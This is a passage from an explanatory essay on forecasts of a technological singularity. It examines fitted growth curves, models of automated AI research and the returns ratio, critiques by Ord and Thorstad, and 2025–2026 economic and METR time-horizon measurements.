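The choice of unit can also produce an infinity. Ord gives the example of a machine's average time between failures. A machine that fails at one task in a hundred completes about a hundred tasks per failure, and one that fails at one in a thousand completes about a thousand. If the failure rate falls steadily to zero, the number of tasks per failure goes to infinity on the day the success rate reaches 100 per cent. A chart of tasks per failure would therefore show a singularity that a chart of the success rate would not.

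The double exponential in the first section has a rising growth rate but stays finite at every date. Ord gives a second example that is closer to real data. If some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure also stays finite at every date. Even thirty months of data cannot establish which pattern will continue.

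### Random discoveries and a spread of dates

The curves discussed so far give a single date, sometimes with a margin for errors in the data. Roodman added chance to a model of world output. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, do the same for AI research, in a model simple enough to solve exactly. New ideas arrive at random times, and each one multiplies the capability of AI software by the same factor. As capability rises, ideas come faster on average. When each idea has a very small effect, the model becomes the general growth equation from the first section.

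The examples use a B of 0.39 and a starting rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. Both values come from a working paper on automated AI research, and the results are explicitly presented as illustrations, not forecasts. With these values, the smooth equation goes to infinity after 16.7 months. With random ideas, the time depends on luck and on how large each idea is.

| Improvement from each idea | Average time to infinity | Range containing 90% of cases | Ideas needed to detect acceleration | Average time left by then |
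|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 months |

If growth comes from hundreds of small ideas, the random waits between them average out, and the date when capability reaches infinity is nearly fixed. With only a few large ideas, a long wait for the first can delay that date, because the first wait is on average the longest. Capability rises in steps in this model, but it still reaches infinity because the waits shrink by a constant proportion on average. A fixed delay before each idea came into use would prevent that.

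The forecast gets better in absolute terms as the explosion approaches, but Li and colleagues prove that its uncertainty stays the same in proportion to the time left. If every idea doubles capability, the standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) is always 37 per cent of the expected time remaining. It is 7 months when 19 months remain on average, and 7 days when 19 days remain. The proportion stays the same because each new idea speeds up everything that follows by the same factor, so the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. This uncertainty remains even for an observer who knows the growth law perfectly and has seen everything so far.

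Real forecasters have a worse problem because they don't know B. If B might be very close to zero, the explosion could be extremely far away, as Moravec's calculations had already shown. Li and colleagues prove that under these conditions the average waiting time is infinite, even if an explosion is certain to come eventually, so an average date would be useless as a summary of the forecast. For one illustrative range of values, half of the explosions occur within about 17 months, but 7 per cent take more than ten years.

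They also work out how many ideas an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. Under steady growth, the average wait between ideas stays the same. Under acceleration, each idea raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by a small amount ℓ, which equals B·ln(1 + h) if each idea improves capability by a fraction h. For small ℓ, the number of ideas needed is approximately

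n = (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z depends on the error rate the observer will accept, and is 1.645 for a rate of 5 per cent in either direction. If B is 0.39 and each idea adds 1 per cent, ℓ is about 0.0039. The first factor is then 3.19 and the second about 40.5, so n is about 129. The exact answer is 130.

The exponent comes from how the evidence builds up. After k ideas, the logarithms of the two arrival rates differ by k times ℓ. Late observations are therefore much more informative than early ones, and the total evidence grows with the cube of the number of ideas. If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs only four times as many ideas.

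In practice, the number of ideas needed matters less than how much time remains after seeing them, and progress in large jumps leaves little warning. If each idea raises capability by 1 per cent, the 130 observations needed take 6.6 months on average, and ten more months remain. If each idea doubles capability, nine observations are enough, but they take 17.3 months and leave less than two months.

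These figures are for an unrealistically well-informed observer, who sees every idea arrive and knows the original rate, the exact size of the possible acceleration and that any acceleration began with the first observation. Li and colleagues think an observer who did not know the original rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though they have not proved it. If the acceleration can be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations is enough. Outsiders also cannot count ideas reliably. OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts in October and had to withdraw three the next day because of a sign error.

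A large sample does not help if the compiler selected the events. In the turning-point forecast above, the rate rises by about half with each event, so ℓ is about 0.41. At that value, fewer than ten gaps would rule out a steady pace, and Modis's list has 28 entries. But the test assumes a complete record, so it would strongly support his pattern even if his choice of events had produced it.

### What to ask of any such curve

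The first question about a fitted curve is who made the data, and whether they assumed anything that could have produced the pattern. DeLong inferred early incomes from population growth, so a curve fitted to his output series partly describes population a second time. Garfinkel traced thousands of years of population figures to one paragraph. Statistical tests on the finished series would not have revealed either problem.

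How much a fit shows also depends on which rival curves the author tried. The obvious rivals are an exponential, an S-curve and a curve with a step change. Comparing them on later data is more informative than comparing them on the data used for the fit. Von Foerster and colleagues discussed the S-curve for other species but did not report fitting one to human population data.

Refitting the curve without some of the data shows how much the predicted date of the singularity depends on them. Leaving out the oldest figures tests whether guesses about antiquity affect the result, and leaving out the newest shows what date the same method would have given ten or twenty years earlier. If the predicted date moves about a year later with each year of new data, as Roodman's nearly did between 2000 and 2019, the predicted singularity remains about as far away as before.

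Finally, there has to be a mechanism that would keep the trend going and a way to notice if that mechanism stops working. For population, the figure to watch was the growth rate, which began to fall more than twenty years before the total dropped below the curve.

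## When feedback produces runaway growth in theory

The usual explanation for the historical acceleration of growth is a feedback loop between people and ideas. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. The loop seems to have broken when families in rich countries began to have fewer children. AI might restore it by allowing higher output to lead to more ideas without more people.

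### People, ideas and food

Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, divides Kremer's argument into two links. More people produce more ideas, and better technology supports more people. The second link comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. A better plough makes a village richer for a generation or two, but more of its children then survive, and their descendants end up on smaller plots with the same income as before.

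The first link matters so much because using an idea does not use it up. Any number of farmers can use the same crop rotation. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains that copying every factory and its workers would therefore double output without any new ideas. If the ideas improved as well, output would more than double.

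In the simplest version of the model, output is A·N^α, where A is the level of technology, N is population, and α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Output per person is then A/N^(1−α). If births and hunger keep this at subsistence, N^(1−α) has to rise in step with A. With α at two thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people. Suppose also that each person has the same small chance of improving technology, so that A grows at the rate g·N. Population then grows at the rate

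(dN/dt)/N = g·N/(1 − α)

A population twice as large grows at twice the rate. This is the general growth equation with B equal to 1, and its solution is a hyperbola. If ideas get harder to find as technology improves, B is lower, but growth still accelerates as long as B stays above zero.

Economists can test each link in the feedback loop separately, without fitting a curve to total growth. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before the industrial era and found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but made little difference to income. The economist Charles Jones likewise describes thousands of years in which technology improved and population grew enormously while living standards hardly rose. The evidence that more people produce more ideas is weaker and comes mainly from Kremer's comparison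 of a few isolated regions.

### How the loop broke

Human reproduction limits population growth to a few per cent a year. Once output grows faster than that, income per person rises however large families are. From about 1880, by Davidson's dating, birth rates in the richest countries fell as incomes rose. After this change, known as the demographic transition, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased their number.

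Once population no longer responded to output, output could still buy machines, but machines alone cannot keep growth accelerating. An office of ten people benefits from its first laptop but has no use for a hundredth. Ideas could also improve, but only as fast as that population could find them.

This explains why growth stopped accelerating. To explain why income per person in the leading economies then grew at a nearly constant 2 per cent a year, many economists use what they call semi-endogenous growth theory. Its central equation is

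dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here A is again the level of technology and E is research effort. λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people do research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of E^λ/A^β, which stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. That requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The returns ratio, r, is λ/β. If r is one half and the number of researchers rises by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops rising, the rate of improvement falls towards zero.

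Over the last eighty years or so, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while income per person has grown at a constant rate, as this equation predicts. Davidson gives about a 75 per cent chance that theories of this type explain the recent period. These theories do not imply that 2 per cent growth will last. The United Nations expects population growth to slow during this century, and with fewer new researchers, technology should improve more slowly.

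Davidson looked for theories in which steady exponential growth continues by itself, and found that nearly all of them require some constant to take one exact value. If it is slightly higher, growth accelerates toward infinity, and if it is slightly lower, growth slows toward zero. The one serious exception was a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms appear just fast enough to spread research effort thinly and hold growth steady. But that model also implies that firms multiply faster than people, and that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. Davidson therefore suspects that the steady growth since 1900 is a transition, though he cannot tell to what.

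On this account, the old trend was real and ended because its mechanism failed. This explanation is stronger than most after-the-fact defences of a failed curve, which are easy to make. Demographers can observe the break in the link between incomes and birth rates directly, and the theory implies that acceleration should stop once that link breaks.

The timing fits only roughly. Roodman found that American income per person has grown at a fairly steady rate since 1820, which is sixty years too early. The growth rate of world population kept rising until the early 1960s, which is easier to explain because poorer countries went through the transition later.

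A rival explanation for the end of the acceleration is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson tested this with several growth models. Growth in the models kept accelerating as long as population responded to output, even though ideas were getting harder to find. It stopped accelerating when population no longer responded, even if research stayed fairly easy. If the models are right, the demographic transition would have been enough to stop the acceleration, but this does not prove it was the cause. Davidson adds that most papers on very long-run growth explain the earlier acceleration differently, as the result of a structural change around the Industrial Revolution.

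### Turning output into researchers

Davidson asks what would happen if Google announced robots that could do any human job for less than a person costs. Factories could build more of them, so extra output would again produce extra workers, including researchers, whose ideas would raise output further. Steam engines and tractors did not create this feedback loop because they replaced physical labor and left the inventing to people.

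Growth could also speed up without any new ideas. A company gains nothing from buying more laptops than its workers can use, but if software can do the workers' jobs as well as they can, buying more equipment keeps adding output. When Davidson changed standard growth models so that machines could replace workers this well, the models typically predicted explosive growth, which he defines as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate.

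Partial automation has a much weaker effect on growth. In a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which Davidson describes, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Growth stays higher only if people keep automating more tasks or eventually automate all of them. This answers the obvious objection that two centuries of automation have not made growth explosive in the richest countries, because those countries automated some tasks and left others, including most research, to people.

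Many economists would reply that annual growth of 30 per cent is far outside anything ever observed. Even China, while catching up with richer countries, never sustained more than about 10 per cent. Davidson answers that the same reasoning would have failed before, since world growth rates of 0.3 per cent a year in 1400 and 3 per cent in 1900 were both unprecedented. The figure for 1400 rests on very poor data, but his argument needs only one such rise, and few people dispute that growth in 1900 was far above anything earlier. He puts the chance that the robots he describes would cause explosive growth at more than one in three.

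### The equation for automated research

In a narrower version of the loop, which leaves out the world economy, AI systems improve AI software, and the better software makes them better researchers, all on the same chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) analyse this version in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on software because a company can start using a better program almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

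Chan and colleagues estimate the possible workforce from computing power. OpenAI's machines can generate roughly ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about half a million tokens on work that a person was given eight hours to do. At that rate, the machines could do the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than present ones.

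The mathematics starts from the semi-endogenous equation, with A now standing for the quality of AI software. AI already does part of this research, but the model assumes that it does all of it. If software then becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. This is the general growth equation again, with B equal to λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r is above 1. The steady-growth formula shows why. It says that A grows r times as fast as E, but under full automation E grows exactly as fast as A. Both can hold only if r is exactly 1. When r is above 1, the researchers added by each improvement are more than enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and the growth rate keeps rising.

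Chan and colleagues use estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three fields of AI research. These average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is 1.39 and B is 0.39. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. Recent estimates put the doubling time of software efficiency at about 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast.

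A becomes infinite soon afterwards. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the infinitely many doublings after the ninth take less than two months in total, and A reaches infinity after 19 months. Li and colleagues got 16.7 months because they treat 4.5 months as the doubling time at the initial growth rate. Growth speeds up during the first doubling, so it takes only 3.9 months. "About 17 months" can therefore be the time to a tenfold acceleration or the time to infinity, depending on whether 4.5 months describes the first doubling or the initial growth rate.

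Chan and colleagues treat an infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only work so fast. They add that r must eventually fall below 1, and that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few per cent a year.

The result depends heavily on the returns ratio, r. The next table varies only r, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

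| Returns ratio r | Time for nine doublings | Pace of progress by then | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 97 months | About a fifth of the starting pace | Never |
| 1 | 41 months | Unchanged | Never |
| 1.2 | 25 months | 3.5 times as fast | 34 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months | 11 times as fast | 19 months |
| 1.9 | 9.6 months | 290 times as fast | 9.6 months |

All these values are compatible with the data. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90 per cent ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. In two of the three fields, the evidence is consistent with progress slowing down after full automation.

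The estimated λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In the standard theory, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The estimate may be high because the number of researchers and computing power rose together, and some of the gains attributed to researchers came from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues list this as a reason why r may be too high. Capping λ at 1 without changing β would put r just below 1, though a new estimate would probably change β as well.

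Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates omit improvements made after a model's main training and better tools for using it. The data also measure how efficiently companies train AI systems, while the number of artificial researchers depends more directly on how efficiently those systems run. Nobody knows whether r is the same for both.

### What the old growth curves add

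Neither λ nor β comes from historical population or output, so the 17-month figure would not change even if every estimate for the years before 1900 turned out to be wrong. The starting growth rate affects the date far more than anything in the historical record. With the same B of 0.39, an economy growing by 3 per cent a year would take more than 80 years to reach infinity.

The historical series could still provide an example of a feedback loop that overcame diminishing returns for thousands of years, which would make it less surprising if another loop did the same. But this example depends on growth having accelerated continuously, and Garfinkel's criticisms leave the evidence for that weak. If growth instead rose in a few separate jumps, each with its own cause, history may contain no such loop.

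History is also a better guide to Davidson's loop than to the software loop. In his loop, robots play the role that children played before 1880, and the economy otherwise works much as it did then. The software loop has no farms or factories, its stock of chips is nearly fixed, and each round takes months rather than a generation. Its returns ratio depends on how hard it is to improve computer programs, and population figures from periods such as the Roman Empire provide no evidence about that.

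The demographic transition may be the most useful part of the record because it shows how such a loop can fail. Von Foerster and his colleagues expected technology to keep feeding the growing population. Food did keep becoming more plentiful, but the growth rate fell because people chose to have fewer children. Someone modelling automated research could make a similar mistake by focusing on the returns ratio and overlooking another link, such as the computing power needed for experiments.

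Taking an exact date from a hyperbola fitted to past growth is therefore a misreading, even if the feedback loop behind the curve was real. The theory instead predicts that progress will accelerate if machines take over all of AI research, r is above 1, and nothing else holds progress back.

### Enormous growth that stays finite

In the power-law equation, any r above 1 makes A reach infinity in finite time. Ord asks how much of this comes from the form of the equation. His alternative from the first section, dA/dt = A·log(A), never reaches infinity. It could apply if A is the number of artificial researchers and each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gets the same result when the growth rate of machine intelligence depends on the logarithm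 of the designer's intelligence.

This case is delicate because raising log(A) to any power above 1, even 1.01, brings the singularity back. Ord would treat the case as little more than a footnote, but the equation also leaves out the time each improvement takes.

He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are so short that an equation for smooth growth is still accurate enough. In AI research the steps can be much longer, since training a leading model can take three months or more.

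If every round takes at least a week, capability stays finite at every date, however large the improvements become, as in the stepwise models of the previous section. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the equation of automated research. With a fixed delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the number of doublings achieved so far eventually grows by about 39 per cent every three months. A then grows far faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite.

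Ord proves that a singularity requires only two conditions. The rounds must shorten towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time, and capability must eventually pass every limit, which it can do even if the gain per round keeps shrinking. Two of his examples, in which capability starts at 1 and the first round takes a year, show how little a singularity has to do with speed.

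In the first example, the second round takes half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, and each round multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability is 2 after 12 months, 8 after 18 months and 2,048 after 22. After 25 months it has 620 digits. It never becomes infinite, because the total length of the rounds grows without limit.

In the second example, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, with the nth round's length proportional to 1/n^1.01, and they add only 1, then a half, then a third to capability. Capability reaches only about 3 after 25 months, so anyone living through the first two years would find the first example far more alarming. But infinitely many rounds of the second take only about 100 years in total, so it is the one with a singularity.

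Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A program might rewrite the instructions around a model in seconds, but the gains from such changes soon run out unless the model improves too. In the more plausible course he describes, progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, generation times shorten and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times are as short as they can be, progress continues at a much faster but steady exponential rate until it approaches some ceiling. Over a long period, this looks like a step change, similar to those Hanson found in economic history.

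During the climb, nobody could tell from the growth rate alone whether it would end this way. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. If the rounds stopped getting shorter, that would be a sign that the acceleration was ending, even while capability was still rising fast.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion. They claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks such an unusual claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.

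One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty medicines approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so chip makers kept Moore's law going only by vastly increasing their research effort. Thorstad adds that artificial researchers would meet the same difficulty, since it lies in the problems rather than the people working on them.

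The models already include this effect, as Thorstad acknowledges. It is β in the equation, and an r above 1 means that the growth of the research workforce outweighs it. The remaining dispute is whether r can stay above 1 while software improves by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad is right that the estimates cannot establish this, because they come from a much smaller range of improvement.

Bottlenecks could also prevent runaway growth. If nine tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad takes this argument from Aghion and his co-authors. Davidson accepts that a single essential task might prevent explosive growth, for instance if people insist on human carers, but replies that firms would have huge incentives to automate such tasks or reorganise work to avoid them. He puts the chance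 that some bottleneck prevents 30 per cent growth at less than half, but says he has spent very little time on the question.

The most serious potential bottleneck in AI research is computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues cite a study suggesting that software alone cannot produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers might be able to learn enough from small experiments, but the available data do not show whether they can. In that study, more efficient software would not remove the problem, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same proportion.

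Thorstad also points to physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions. These facts matter less for a loop that improves software on existing chips, though software must have limits of its own. The methods in use could reach a limit long before they reach the physical ones, so Kendiukhov is too quick to conclude that a model can ignore physical limits because they are so remote.

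Thorstad's most original argument is about how to measure intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows so much more slowly than computing power, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

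Ord's discussion of chess ratings weakens this argument. Ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The same progress can be linear or exponential, depending on the scale. This removes one reason to think that returns are poor, without showing that they are good.

The economic models avoid the problem by measuring efficiency, meaning how many artificial researchers a given set of chips can run. Ord therefore calls their result a labour explosion. Chan and colleagues admit that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

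Finally, Thorstad complains that the philosophers who defend the hypothesis give hardly any evidence that rapid growth would last. Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer builds a proportionally more intelligent machine, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

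Ho and Whitfill's estimates are much better evidence than the example of Turing because they use records from three fields of research. But they describe a period when people did the research and cannot show what happens after a thousandfold improvement. Ord largely agrees with Thorstad on this point. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the entire future course of the returns, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it.

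### A decade of progress in a year

Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence passes the human level, from a strong one, in which it becomes infinite at a finite date. A weak singularity needs no acceleration, as in Sandberg's example of steady progress. Chan and colleagues worry about a case between the two, in which years' worth of advances happen in months and governments have too little time to respond.

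If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Ord thinks even this could be dangerous. The process in Thorstad's example, which can become at most ten times as fast, could never be infinitely fast but could still accelerate this much. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year never reaches a singularity, but it becomes almost fourteen times as large in ten years.

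A finite acceleration also requires much weaker assumptions. The tenfold speed-up in the example with an r of 1.39 requires the returns ratio to hold for about nine doublings, or a 500-fold improvement in software. If r then fell to 1, progress would stop accelerating but continue at eleven times its original pace. If r fell to 1 after only three doublings, the pace would be a little more than twice the original. Researchers can measure returns over three doublings, which take about a year at the present rate of progress, but not all the way to infinity.

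## Measurements of AI and the economy in 2025 and 2026

The sign of a singularity in current data would be a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. Most people who declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun cited no such figures. Economists and AI researchers now publish enough data to compare doubling times from one period to the next, although most of the AI data go back only a few years.

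### What an economic singularity would do to national accounts

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017; journal version 2021) worked out what official statistics should show if computers were about to make growth explode. Nordhaus argues that cheaper computing does not automatically speed up the economy, because most production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace these other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of capital to labour changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent.

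In his model,

growth of output = α·(h + growth of capital) + (1 − α)·n

where α is capital's share of income, h is the rate at which technology improves capital, and n is the growth rate of labour. If the elasticity is below 1, α falls towards zero and output ends up growing no faster than the workforce. At exactly 1, α is constant and growth is steady. Above 1, α rises towards 1, and the economy increasingly consists of capital producing more capital.

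Once α is close to 1, capital grows at a rate proportional to its quality, which grows exponentially. In Nordhaus's example, quality improves by 10 per cent a year, so the economy's growth rate eventually doubles about every seven years. He defines the economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20 per cent a year. It is not a finite-time singularity, because output follows a double exponential. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth rises beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 per cent a year, because output is enormous even though workers receive only a tiny share of it.

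Nordhaus derived five tests from this model and added a sixth for growth that official statistics miss. His data ended around 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous, close to 1 | No regular estimate |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Above the 2010s, below 2024 |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Positive, but a century away | Still rising |
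| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Economists disagree about the expected direction |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Positive, but over a century away | Still rising |
| Productivity rises quickly but official figures miss it | Negative | No regular estimate |

Growth could also speed up if consumers spent a growing share of their income on the goods whose production improves fastest. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of American spending since 1929 and found a slight shift away from those goods, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

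The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of his tests, adds others and updates the results every month. On 1 July 2026 the lab graded six of the twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. The neutral ones include output growth and both measures of productivity. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

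The lab grades each indicator by comparing it with simulations in which its trend stays flat from 2010 onwards. A value above 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, so an indicator can reach that grade by rising at the same pace as before. The lab describes both of its strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, as continuing their historical upward trends. Both are moving in the direction Nordhaus's model requires, but neither is evidence of acceleration.

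Capital's share of output is also rising slowly. Labour's share of output in American business outside farming fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Nordhaus's simulation reaches 20 per cent growth when capital's share passes 80 per cent, and he measured an increase of 0.47 percentage points a year. If the 47 per cent that goes to everything other than labour is counted as capital's share, it would reach 80 per cent at that pace around 2097, close to his estimate of 2100.

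One of the Stanford indicators comes close to measuring Davidson's loop, in which machines build more machines. It estimates the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. At 100 per cent, production would need no paid labour. The figure for electronics is flat or slightly falling. Real interest rates are somewhat high, which could be because people expect to be much richer soon and so save less, but heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

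### World output and American productivity

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026, down from 3.5 per cent in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The table converts this and other growth rates into doubling times. The figure for 2000 to 2019 comes from Roodman's series, and the American figures measure output per hour of work outside farming.

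| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |
| World output | 2025 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| World output | 2026, forecast | 3.1% | 23 years |
| World output | 2027, forecast | 3.4% | 21 years |
| American productivity | 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| American productivity | 2024 | 3.2% | 22 years |
| American productivity | 2025 | 2.3% | 30 years |
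| American productivity | Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 33 years |

World output is doubling a little more slowly than it did before 2020. A war in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel, and the IMF's deputy research director said growth would have fallen to 2.5 per cent if countries had not drawn on reserves and switched suppliers. Investment in AI has offset part of the damage, especially in countries that make the hardware. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* reports the IMF's view that growth is moving between countries rather than simply slowing or accelerating worldwide. Building data centres adds to output as any construction does, but an economic singularity would depend on what the machines produce afterwards.

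American productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but growth peaked in 2024, according to the revised annual figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*. Growth was strong in the third quarter of 2026, at an annualised 3.6 per cent, but single quarters vary a great deal.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth. Based on output per hour through the end of 2025, it estimates a 57 per cent chance that the United States is in a high-growth period. The estimate is only 21 per cent based on total factor productivity, which also accounts for how much equipment workers have. So far, workers seem to be producing more mainly because firms have bought them more equipment.

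The same gap opened in the mid-1990s, before the computer boom showed up clearly in total factor productivity. When the San Francisco economists gave their model only the data up to 1997, it could not identify that boom with confidence either. They see this as a reason for cautious optimism. But the 1990s boom was a step change that later reversed, and growth in the 2010s was slow. A second such boom would raise American incomes but would not bring a singularity closer.

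### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, a measure with no fixed maximum. It pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. This "time horizon" reflects how long the task takes people, and the model usually finishes several times faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

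Those three periods overlap. METR's estimates for individual models make it possible to compare successive ones.

| Period | Models at start and end | Task length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 to 60 minutes | 174 days |
| February to November 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 to 320 minutes | 113 days |

The doubling time fell by about a third. A hyperbola fitted to these three models reaches infinity in December 2027. However, METR's error range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If 170 is right, the second doubling time is 182 days, which means growth slowed slightly and the curve no longer reaches infinity. The range probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because a poor choice of tasks would shift both 2025 models in the same direction. Even so, the predicted date is very unreliable, since one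 plausible correction would eliminate it.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The doubling time since 2023 then dropped from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for old models fell and those for recent ones rose. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but says they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore show a slightly different trend.

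METR defends fitting an exponential in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, having found that it fits the models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola does. METR also rejects an S-curve, because nothing in the data suggests a slowdown. The comparison with a hyperbola ends before most of the faster growth of 2025, so it does not rule out a recent acceleration.

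*METR time horizons now 10x year* accepts that progress sped up, to about tenfold a year, but predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027. The essay attributes the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. While this training uses only a small part of companies' computing power, they can expand it much faster than their total computing power. Once it takes up a sizeable share, it can grow only as fast as the total. If this is right, the shorter doubling time came from a one-off shift of computing power to reinforcement learning, not from AI improving itself.

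Later measurements can hardly settle the matter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, and that METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 was 129 days in October. The estimate had barely changed after nine months of further results, which is consistent with steady exponential growth. But METR warns that its results above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured the human time for only five of those and estimated the rest.

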